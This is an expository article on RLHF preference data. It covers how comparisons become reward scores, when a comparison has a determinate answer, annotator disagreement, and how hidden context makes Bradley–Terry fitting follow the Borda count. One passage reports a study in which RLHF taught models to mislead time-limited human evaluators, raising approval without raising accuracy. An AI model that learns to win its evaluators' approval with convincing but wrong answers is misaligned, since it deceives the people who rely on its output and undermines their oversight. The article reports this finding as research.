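# Task context and answer determinacy in preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback

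## How a comparison between two responses becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as an exact rule, such as the clarity of an explanation or the usefulness of advice. Each training example is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response is better. An annotator provides the label. Annotators are usually paid contractors, though a language model can also do the labelling.

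Which of two responses is better often depends on more than the request. Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list, and one response keeps the items in their original order while the other is shorter but doesn't preserve the order. If the list is a log of events, the user needs the order, but for a mailing list the shorter function may be better. The list's purpose is part of the task context, which is everything beyond the request that affects which response is better, including the user's aims and background, attached files, earlier turns of the conversation, and the criteria for judging. A comparison is determinate when the information given is enough to establish which response is better or that they are equally good, so this comparison is not determinate without the list's purpose.

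How much harm the missing purpose does depends on how training uses the label, and on who has which information along the way.

### From prompts to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known account of the process. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model built to continue text, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The researchers collected prompts that customers had typed into a web interface for OpenAI's models, and added some that contractors wrote. The contractors, about 40 in all, first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The researchers then sampled four to nine responses to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine responses could yield 36 pairwise comparisons.

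To these comparisons the researchers fitted a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, the score. In the last stage the policy, which is the language model under training, wrote responses to prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses became more likely. The quantity that the algorithm maximised was, in essence,

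r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the probability that the policy gives to the response, and π₀ the probability that the model gave to it before reinforcement learning began. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. One reason for it, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, explain, is that a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on.

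No annotator takes part in this last stage. Whatever the annotators had in mind reaches the policy only through the score.

### Who has which information

| | Receives | Lacks | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Own purpose and circumstances | | The prompt |
| Annotator | The prompt, any earlier turns, the competing responses, the labelling instructions | The user's purpose, unless the prompt states it or the annotator wrote the prompt | A choice or a ranking |
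| Reward model | The prompt and one response at a time; in training, also which response won | The annotator's reasons, assumptions and outside knowledge | A score |
| Policy | The prompt; in training, also the effect of the score | The competing responses, the label, the labelling instructions | A response |

The table describes the usual arrangement, and information can be lost at any row. At OpenAI, it was lost between the user and the annotator. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The contractors could not see where the user meant to use the response, and the researchers acknowledged that contractors might misread what the user intended.

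*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic project in which crowd workers held their own conversations with a model, received two responses at each turn and picked one. Because the workers were also the users, they knew what their requests were for, but the reward model received only the transcript. If a worker wanted a list kept in its original order but never typed that, the data recorded the worker's choice without the reason for it. Information that influences a label without reaching the reward model is called hidden context.

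In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert mentions that practitioners have not settled whether the user who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since people tend to reward a model for agreeing with them.

Some of what the annotator knows is also lost when the label is stored. Anthropic's interface let workers express how strongly they preferred a response. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as wins of equal weight. Lambert reports that other projects also reduce graded preferences to a binary label for training.

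### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers mostly use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a latent score, and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a growing lead pushes the probability towards 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all comparisons:

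loss = −ln σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )

If the reward model gives both responses the same score, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2.2 higher than the other, the loss falls to about 0.1, and if it scores 2.2 lower, the loss rises to 2.3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

Now suppose that many judges compare the same pair and a share p of them prefers response A. Write d for the score of A minus the score of B. The average loss on this pair is

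L(d) = −p · ln σ(d) − (1 − p) · ln(1 − σ(d))

and its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, so where σ(d) = p. Solving for d gives

d = ln( p / (1 − p) )

If 90% of judges prefer A, the fitted score difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. If 70% do, it is about 0.85. If the judges split evenly, it is 0, and the reward favors neither response. With enough judges, the score difference therefore reflects how divided they were.

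The result holds well beyond this single pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that whenever some set of scores can reproduce the true shares, minimising the loss recovers those shares for the pairs that the data cover. Otherwise the procedure settles on the nearest set of shares that scores can express. Only differences count here. Adding five points to every score changes no probability, and a score of 3 means nothing on its own. (OpenAI shifted its scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero.)

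Scores cannot express every pattern of preference. If A beats B with 90% probability and B beats C with 90% probability, the odds multiply to 81 to 1, so the model predicts that A beats C in about 99% of cases. Real judges' preferences may not fit that prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including that preferences follow a single scalar reward and that there are no annotator effects, and notes that they are often violated in practice. The assumption about annotators matters most for task context. Suppose 70% of annotators imagine an event log when they read the request about duplicates, and the rest imagine a mailing list. The fitted difference of 0.85 then reflects what this pool of annotators tends to imagine, not how good the response is for either kind of user.

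### What a single label leaves out

The derivation needed many judges for one pair, which preference data seldom have. At OpenAI, most comparisons received a label from only one contractor, because of cost. With one label in favour of A, the loss on the pair is −ln σ(d), where d is the score difference. Its derivative, σ(d) − 1, is negative for every finite d, so the loss keeps falling as d grows and the best fit is an infinite score difference. The label would also be the same whether 51% or 99% of judges preferred A, so it contains no estimate of p.

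Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give an example with three options in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2, and one comparison of options 1 and 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, option 1 wins each comparison with probability 0.73. The thousand comparisons are enough to estimate this probability well for options 1 and 2. Option 3 wins its only comparison with probability 0.27, and if it does, the fitted scores put it infinitely far ahead of option 1. A policy that maximises the fitted score then picks option 3, whose true reward is 0.

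A neural reward model doesn't usually end up with infinite scores, because it uses the same parameters for every comparison and developers stop training early. When labels on similar comparisons conflict, the network learns something like an average for that kind of comparison. Decent evidence that this works comes from Bai and colleagues, who checked their reward models on held-out comparisons. Models trained on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that annotators preferred a response about as often as the score difference implied. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, and the researchers found significant failures when a policy pushed scores much higher.

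But this kind of calibration is a property of groups of comparisons, and the reward model can group them only by the text it receives. Two requests with the same wording but different unstated purposes therefore fall into the same group. The score can be wrong for both users even if the model is very well calibrated on that group.

### How often early annotators agreed

When several people label the same pair, their agreement gives some indication of p. Random choice would produce 50% agreement, and two early studies measured higher rates. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, which they called poor. Ouyang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time.

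The gap between 63% and 72.6% is weak evidence of which company had the clearer comparisons, because the first figure measures agreement between researchers and crowd workers and the second measures agreement among annotators. The companies also selected people differently. OpenAI chose contractors partly for their agreement with researchers on a test task. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that Anthropic chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues and did not filter them by agreement.

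An average agreement rate also doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs. If everyone picks the same response on 45% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 55%, two annotators will agree on 72.5% of pairs. If every pair instead splits annotators 84 to 16, two annotators will agree on about 73%. These datasets call for very different treatment, because more than half of the labels in the first are noise, while every pair in the second has a clear favourite.

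Part of the disagreement seems to come from the pairs themselves. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF study, reported significant disagreement even among people who understood the task similarly, and attributed it to the lack of an unambiguous right answer, especially when the outputs resembled each other. RLHF produces many such pairs, because both responses often come from the same model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion may have brought out facts and criteria that settled the choice, or the researchers may have given way to each other, and the figures don't distinguish between these explanations. Taking the most common label of three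 annotators helped less, raising agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

### Rewards from a reference answer

Much current training also uses rewards that don't involve preferences. For a mathematics problem, the developer stores a reference answer, and a program checks whether the response matches it. For code, the program runs tests. A correct response might get a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer to check.

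Checking a response against a reference answer grades it on its own, whereas a comparison only ranks it against another response. Lambert stresses in his textbook chapter that the preferred response need not be correct, since both responses to a prompt can be wrong. A developer can also create comparisons without an annotator by pairing a response that passed the check with one that failed.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way of training on such rewards. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and each receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Responses with values above zero become more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets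 +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The rewards can also come from a reward model, so a developer can train on checked answers and on preferences in the same run.

### How much of current practice is public

Outsiders know little about how today's commercial models combine these sources. Lambert wrote in his chapter that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model had published all of its human preference data with an account of how it was gathered. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of such data. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest systems is also unknown.

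Labelling instructions determine what annotators take into account, but companies normally keep them private. OpenAI released its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later deleted them; Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it. He argues that because industrial RLHF is closed, outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its annotators received. The detailed accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic are from 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what either company shows its annotators today.

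## What a comparison must contain to have a determinable answer

An annotator can nearly always pick one of two responses, even when the comparison doesn't contain enough information to determine the choice. The label looks the same either way, so anyone building or inspecting a dataset has to check whether the prompt, responses and labelling instructions provide that information.

### Determinacy in terms of intents

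Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, start from the user's intent, meaning what the user wants and why. Each response y has a utility u(i, y) for each intent i. The user writes a prompt, which reveals the intent only in part. The annotator infers an intent from the prompt and prefers response A to response B with the Bradley–Terry probability for that intent:

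P(A beats B | i) = σ( u(i, A) − u(i, B) )

Several intents could usually have led to the same prompt. If p(i | x) is the probability of intent i given prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers A is an average over the possible intents:

P(A beats B | x) = Σᵢ p(i | x) · σ( u(i, A) − u(i, B) )

Suppose the earlier request to remove duplicates is equally likely to concern an event log or a mailing list. For the log, the function that preserves order (A) has a utility 2.2 higher than the shorter function (B), so annotators who imagine a log prefer A 90% of the time. For the mailing list, B's utility is 2.2 higher, so annotators prefer A 10% of the time. The average preference rate for A is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A reward model fitted to this average gives both functions the same score, although either kind of user would have a clear preference.

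Now suppose that the two functions differ only in the name of a variable. Neither function is better for either purpose, so the probability is again 0.5. Adding annotators wouldn't distinguish this pair from the first, because the votes on both would approach an even split. Adding a sentence about the list's purpose would distinguish them, because it moves the probability for the first pair to 0.9 or 0.1 and leaves the second at 0.5.

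The utility difference for each intent, in the model of Pitis and colleagues, therefore gives a better definition of determinacy than the average probability does. A comparison is determinate, given the information x, if u(i, A) − u(i, B) has the same sign for practically every intent that is plausible given x, or is practically zero for all of them. The duplicates comparison is indeterminate because the sign depends on the list. It would still be indeterminate if 70% of the lists were logs, although the average of 0.66 would look like a mild preference, which no user in the example has.

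For training, it is enough that a judgement holds in plausible contexts, meaning those of the people likely to send the prompt. The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement basic if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances, and Pitis and colleagues use his distinction to argue that many comparisons, perhaps most, ask for judgements that are not basic. Hardly any comparison would be determinate by Sen's standard, since someone writing a quiz might want a believable wrong answer to "What is the capital of France?" Agreement among annotators does not prove that a comparison is determinate, because their labels will also be unanimous if they all happen to imagine the same context, such as an event log.

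A single sentence of context can be enough to settle a comparison. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate over 20,000 examples in pairs, where the same prompt and responses come with two contexts that reverse the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. If the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, one essay wins, and if it is the economic impact on the food industry, the other does. Without a criterion, every model they tested picked the intended response about half the time. With it, GPT-4 Turbo reached 90%, and a smaller model that they had trained on such pairs reached 98.5%. They designed the examples so that context would be decisive and easy to apply, so these figures are no guide to how often real comparisons need it. (They also derive a bound that splits a reward model's error into mistakes about the context and mistakes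 about preferences within it.)

### Does the prompt reveal what the user wants?

One way to test a prompt is to look for a follow-up question whose answer would change the label. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used language models to write such questions. For "Is coffee good for you?", one such question is whether the user has hypertension. The missing facts can concern the user, such as their expertise, location or profession, or the desired response, such as its length, level of detail, format or intended audience.

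Prompts that need such questions seem to be common. Malaviya and colleagues drew 3,580 queries from five datasets used to evaluate language models and had GPT-4o classify them, allowing several categories per query. It classed 18% as incomplete, 2% as ambiguous, 19% as subjective and 76% as open-ended. Three language models unanimously labelled 1,881 of the queries (53%) as needing more context.

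That 53% is probably too high as an estimate of indeterminate comparisons. Whether a query needs context depends on the query alone, but whether a comparison is determinate also depends on the responses, so the same prompt can appear in both determinate and indeterminate comparisons. For example, an open-ended request to explain how vaccines work has many good answers, but if one response is accurate and the other confuses vaccines with antibiotics, every plausible reader is better off with the accurate one.

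Malaviya and colleagues also tested whether context helps evaluators agree. In the cleanest test, the responses stayed the same and only the evaluators received the context. Agreement among human evaluators rose by 3 to 5 percentage points for the three pairs of models they compared, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Agreement among model evaluators rose by 8 to 11 points, and all of the increases were significant. Each human result covers only 100 examples, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

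### Does the annotator have everything the prompt refers to?

If a user asks for a summary of an attached contract and the dataset doesn't include the contract, the annotator can judge only whether a summary reads well, and may prefer one that invents a termination clause. Annotators face the same problem when a user says "make it shorter" and the earlier turn is missing, or asks about an error message in a screenshot that the dataset doesn't include.

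*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a paper on collecting human labels, observes that language researchers rarely give annotators much context, in effect treating it as irrelevant. It cites a study of hate speech in which annotators judged texts differently once they knew the writer's probable race or dialect. Telling annotators how their labels will be used can also change how they judge the same material.

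### Do the instructions state the criterion?

Many labelling tasks ask which response is more helpful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Suppose a user writes that she has just lost her job. If one response offers sympathy and the other gives the steps for claiming unemployment benefit, these annotators will disagree even if they picture the same user. Repeating the task with the same annotator won't expose the problem, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" gives consistent labels.

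A clear instruction names the criterion and ranks it against any that might conflict with it. In the annotation protocol from *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, annotators saw the prompt, a reference answer, two anonymous responses and a short criterion. Correctness came first, and length, fluency, politeness and formatting counted only when the responses were otherwise tied.

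General instructions can't anticipate every item, so *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) attached a guideline to each comparison. A language model drafted the guideline, along with notes on the qualities a user would want and on how objective and controversial the choice was. For the most reliable part of the dataset, human annotators checked and edited these drafts. An item-specific guideline can remove a lot of uncertainty, but it can also introduce an arbitrary choice unnoticed. If the drafting model assumes that the list is an event log, the labels will be consistent but will serve users with mailing lists poorly.

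### Can the annotator check the claims that decide the matter?

A comparison can be determinate and still get the wrong label. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or ten minutes to judge a program. Other readers, working without a time limit, had established the right answers to the passage questions. The evaluators were wrong on 31% to 43% of the model's outputs before RLHF, depending on the task and training setup, and on 46% to 59% afterwards. RLHF had barely made the model's answers more accurate, but people approved of them more often.

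On the passage questions the evaluators had only two options, so an error rate of 59% is worse than chance. The rates may not carry over to preference labelling elsewhere, because the time limits were tight, the models were small, and the evaluators judged single outputs. But more annotators working under the same limits would not have fixed these labels, because many would have believed the same convincing mistake. Liu and colleagues required their annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question.

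### Does the reward model receive what the annotator used?

Whether a comparison has a determinate answer depends on the information available. A search result or a guideline can therefore make a comparison determinate for the annotator but not for a reward model that lacks it. Liu and colleagues used their guidelines to obtain labels and to find similar comparisons, but the reward model scored each response from the conversation alone.

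How much is lost depends on whether the reward model can reconstruct the missing information. If an annotator looks up the boiling point of ethanol, the reward model may well have learned it from its original training text. If the annotator uses a spreadsheet that only they saw, the label is correct, but the reward model can't have learned the spreadsheet's contents. It can only fit the label using features it has access to, such as length or a confident tone.

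### Could the policy have written the better response?

Suppose a user asks how late the pharmacy on Mill Road is open. One response says 8 p.m., and the other recommends checking the pharmacy's website. The annotator looks up the hours, finds that 8 p.m. is right, and picks the first response. The intent was clear, the claim was easy to check, and the reward model could even be given the search result. But a policy without a search tool can only produce the winning response by guessing, so the label rewards a lucky guess. The developer can give the policy a search tool, or have annotators prefer the second response whenever the policy has none.

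### Determinable questions and determinate comparisons

The pharmacy question has an answer, but the policy cannot derive it from the information it has, so for that policy the question is unanswerable. Unanswerable questions can still belong in preference data, because annotators judge responses, and one response to an unanswerable question can be clearly better than another. Conversely, a question with exactly one right answer can come with two responses that nobody could rank without knowing more.

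| | Determinate comparison | Indeterminate comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question:** "What is 17 × 24?" | One response gives 408, which is correct. The other gives 398. | One response shows a sound method but slips in the addition and gives 398. The other gives 410 with no working. A pupil learns more from the first, while someone who needs a rough figure is closer with the second. |
| **Unanswerable question:** "What was my grandmother's maiden name?", with no information about her | One response points out that the conversation doesn't contain the name. The other invents one. | Both responses point out that the name is missing. One stops there, and the other adds a page on searching civil records. Which is better depends on whether the user wants to research her family. |

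If both responses invent a name, the comparison is determinate: they are equally bad, and the correct label is a tie. An annotator who has to choose a winner will produce a random label, and the reward model may learn from whatever the chosen name has in common with other winners. In the protocol from *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, annotators could choose "Tie" for equally good responses and "Both bad / cannot judge" for the rest. The second option is useful, but it combines pairs in which both responses are clearly wrong with items that nobody can judge reliably. A dataset builder would do better to record these separately, because replacing a response would repair the clearly wrong pairs, while the other items may need more context.

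### How often annotators' preferences diverge

The best available evidence on how often comparisons fail in practice comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They obtained individual annotators' labels for two datasets, which had previously been public only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four annotators who either chose a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons, each judged by three to five annotators who scored the two responses separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

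Preferences counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this measure, preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. In 11% and 15% respectively, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The lower total for HelpSteer2 doesn't necessarily mean that its prompts were clearer, because the datasets had different annotators, and MultiPref's chose between responses while HelpSteer2's scored each response separately.

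Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging comparisons and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task: the responses address different valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity: the responses assume different levels of expertise | 10% | 10% |
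| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limited capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

The percentages are shares of the diverging comparisons, and each column adds up to about 160% because a comparison can have several causes. An example of underspecification is a HelpSteer2 prompt that asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One response describes the server in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. An example of verbosity is a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, with responses of 356 and 53 words.

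These shares are rough. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 comparisons from each dataset, and three of the researchers then coded 50 new comparisons from each. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Even with 100 comparisons, sampling error alone means that a measured share of 20% could reflect a true share between about 12% and 28%. The difference between 20% and 22% for underspecification is therefore too small to interpret, but the shares for errors and verbosity are large enough in both datasets to take seriously.

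Multiplying the rates shows that underspecification contributed to divergence in about 8% of all comparisons in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2, while verbosity contributed in about 15% and 11%, respectively. But the underspecification figures understate how often missing context was involved, because Zhang and colleagues count only prompts with distinct readings, whereas Malaviya and colleagues also treat the desired length, format and level of expertise as missing context. For example, a note that the user has never studied physics could settle which explanation of Schrödinger's cat is better. In another of the examples, only a direct account of the user's taste seems likely to settle which of two recipes for refried beans better imitates "Jabberwocky".

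Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table partly supports them, since errors in the responses account for a minority of cases. However, they identified causes by reading the comparisons, and a large difference in length doesn't prove that length decided anyone's vote. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels may not express a preference at all, because people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Judgements of harm are especially contested, though, and they accept that comparisons with clear differences in quality probably do measure stable preferences.

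Disagreement among annotators is also an imperfect sign of indeterminacy, since they may disagree on a determinate comparison when some of them miss an error. Disagreement still matters for training, because Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

### Remedies for different kinds of indeterminacy

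Majority voting, the usual response to disagreement, works if the minority made random mistakes, but it works poorly when a contract is missing or a criterion is unclear. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three sources of disagreement in safety labelling. They recommend better training and quality control where annotators misunderstood or mishandled the task, clearer wording where the rules are ambiguous, and deliberation about how to accommodate different views where people's values differ. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, adds the data as a source, including ambiguous or poor-quality text, and warns that the sources interact.

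With the further requirements that preference data bring, the kinds of failure and their remedies can be set out as follows.

| What is wrong | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt fits purposes that call for different responses | A fact about the user would reverse the label | Add the fact to the prompt, or include a response that asks for it |
| Material is missing | The annotator can judge only style | Restore the material or discard the comparison |
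| The criterion has several readings | Annotators are consistent individually but differ from each other | Name the criterion and rank it against competing ones |
| The annotator can't check the deciding claim | Labels change with more time or better tools | Provide the time, the tools or a reference answer |
| The reward model lacks information that the annotator used | The label makes sense only with a file, search result or guideline outside the reward model's input | Add the information to that input |
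| The policy lacks information that the better response needs | The policy could only have guessed the winning answer | Supply the information, or prefer abstention |
| Tastes or values differ | Disagreement persists with full context and a clear criterion | Keep the split as a soft label, or adopt an explicit rule |
| The responses are equally good or equally bad | No plausible context would favour either | Record a tie |
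| An annotator was careless or had no real preference | The same person contradicts earlier labels | Relabel, or give that person's labels less weight |

A fault in one row can look like a fault in another until someone tries the remedy. If annotators disagree over whether a long or a short answer is better, stating the user's purpose may bring them to agree, in which case the split had little to do with taste. Unclear rules and differing values are the hardest to tell apart. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule against "offensive language" that doesn't cover quotation for educational purposes. A developer can clarify the rule in one sentence, but has to decide whose view of offence to adopt.

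## What a reward model learns when the deciding information is hidden

If nobody repairs or removes an indeterminate comparison, the reward model trains on it like any other. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives the scores a reward model learns when its input lacks some of the information that determined the labels.

### The hidden-context model

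In their model, a response a has utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. The annotator's choice depends on z, but the reward model receives only a. For a given z, the annotator picks the response with the higher utility, or chooses at random if the utilities are equal. The probability that a beats b in the data is therefore

p(a, b) = P( u(a, z) > u(b, z) ) + ½ · P( u(a, z) = u(b, z) )

where the probabilities depend on how common each context is. The formula resembles the average over intents that Pitis and colleagues use, but z can be anything that affects the label. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe four sources of hidden context:

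- Partial observability. The annotator has information that the reward model lacks, such as the date. Advice to sow tomatoes this weekend may be good in April and bad in October.
- Several objectives. A developer merges comparisons that annotators judged by different criteria. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, has one part with labels for helpfulness and another with labels for harmlessness.
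- Diverse annotators. A developer pools labels from people with different preferences and doesn't tell the reward model who gave which label.
- Noisy judgement. The same person's estimate of a response varies, for instance because they skim it and miss its best paragraph. The model represents this as a random error added to each response's utility.

A developer could record the date, the objective or the annotator's identity and give it to the reward model, which is impossible with random error.

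### Why the scores follow the Borda count

In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response to the same prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting gives response a a higher reward than response b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

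The proof builds on the derivative of the loss for a single pair, which is σ(d) − p, where d is the score difference and p the share of annotators who prefer the first response. Each response takes part in many pairs, and at the minimum of the loss the derivatives for all its pairs must add up to zero. For every response a, this gives

Σ_b σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ_b p(a, b)

The right side is the number of wins response a would get on average if it were compared with every response once, and the left side is the number the scores predict. Fitting therefore matches each response's total wins, even if no set of scores can match the result of every pair. If we count comparing a response with itself as half a win on both sides, the left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

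Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Those early versions assumed that the true shares follow the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem doesn't need that assumption, but it does need others:

- The data contain unlimited labels.
- The pairs are a uniform random sample from a fixed, finite set of responses.
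- Each response can receive any score, whatever the scores of the others.
- The loss has a minimum. A small penalty on large scores guarantees this.

Real reward models meet none of the first three conditions. The theorem describes the optimum of the loss, which a neural network trained on limited data only approximates.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a small simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 had a utility equal to their number. Higher options had a utility of either zero or twice their number, depending on a hidden coin flip. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from average utility. For example, the option numbered 1 has the highest average utility, but its Borda count is 0.55, the same as the option numbered 0.45.

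### How other responses affect the ranking

A response's Borda count depends on which other responses it is compared with. Suppose that when annotators read the request to remove duplicates, 60% imagine an event log and 40% imagine a mailing list. Function A preserves the order of the items, and function B is shorter. Function C is a copy of B with confusing variable names, so everyone prefers B to C. Annotators who imagine a log rank A first, and those who imagine a mailing list rank it last.

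| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: preserves order | | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B: shorter | 40% | | 100% | 0.7 |
| C: B with confusing names | 40% | 0% | | 0.2 |

B gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer A to B and A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) mentions this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head. Solving the equation above gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A's, which implies that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Without C, an inferior copy of B, in the data, A would rank first, ahead of B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

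Near-copies are common in preference data. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. It works for paraphrases as well as exact copies, but the developer has to decide how to measure similarity.

They also point out that many developers replace individual votes with the majority's choice before fitting. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A beats both of the others, so it would come first. The top-ranked function therefore depends on whether the developer stores individual votes or majorities.

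### How a weak majority preference outweighs a strong minority preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Some responses include information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose response A explains the grant and response B uses the space for other advice, with the following utilities:

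| | Share of students | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income students | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Low-income students | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | 2 | 0.8 |

If each student chooses the response with the higher utility, B wins 80% of comparisons. B's fitted score then exceeds A's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, even though A's average utility is more than twice B's. If the choices instead include random error, with each group following the Bradley–Terry formula with these utilities, B still wins about 58% of comparisons.

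Reinforcement learning can make the difference much larger. At the optimum of the objective from the first section, training multiplies the starting odds of B against A by e^(1.39/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of 4. If the two responses were equally likely initially, the policy then explains the grant to 20% of students, regardless of income. With β = 0.1, the factor is about a million, and almost no student hears about the grant.

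More labels of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose the low-income students valued A at only 2. A's average utility would be 0.4, so B would be better on average, but the labels would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method that receives only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for methods that have no information about the annotators. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also warns that the Borda ranking can differ greatly from the ranking by average utility, even with infinite data.

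This is because the Borda count is an average of percentiles, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show. A response's percentile is calculated by utility within each hidden context, then averaged over the contexts. Once A is the best response for low-income students, raising its utility for them from 2 to 10 doesn't change its percentile.

The worst-case loss grows as annotators become more reliable. Halpern and colleagues report this for utilities between 0 and 1, using a parameter η to measure how consistently annotators choose the response they value more. For large η, the best achievable average utility can be about η times that of the Borda winner or more, but never more than a constant multiple of η² times it. This is probably because an annotator who sometimes picks the less valued response reveals that the two were close, while a perfectly consistent annotator gives the same label whether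 the difference is tiny or huge.

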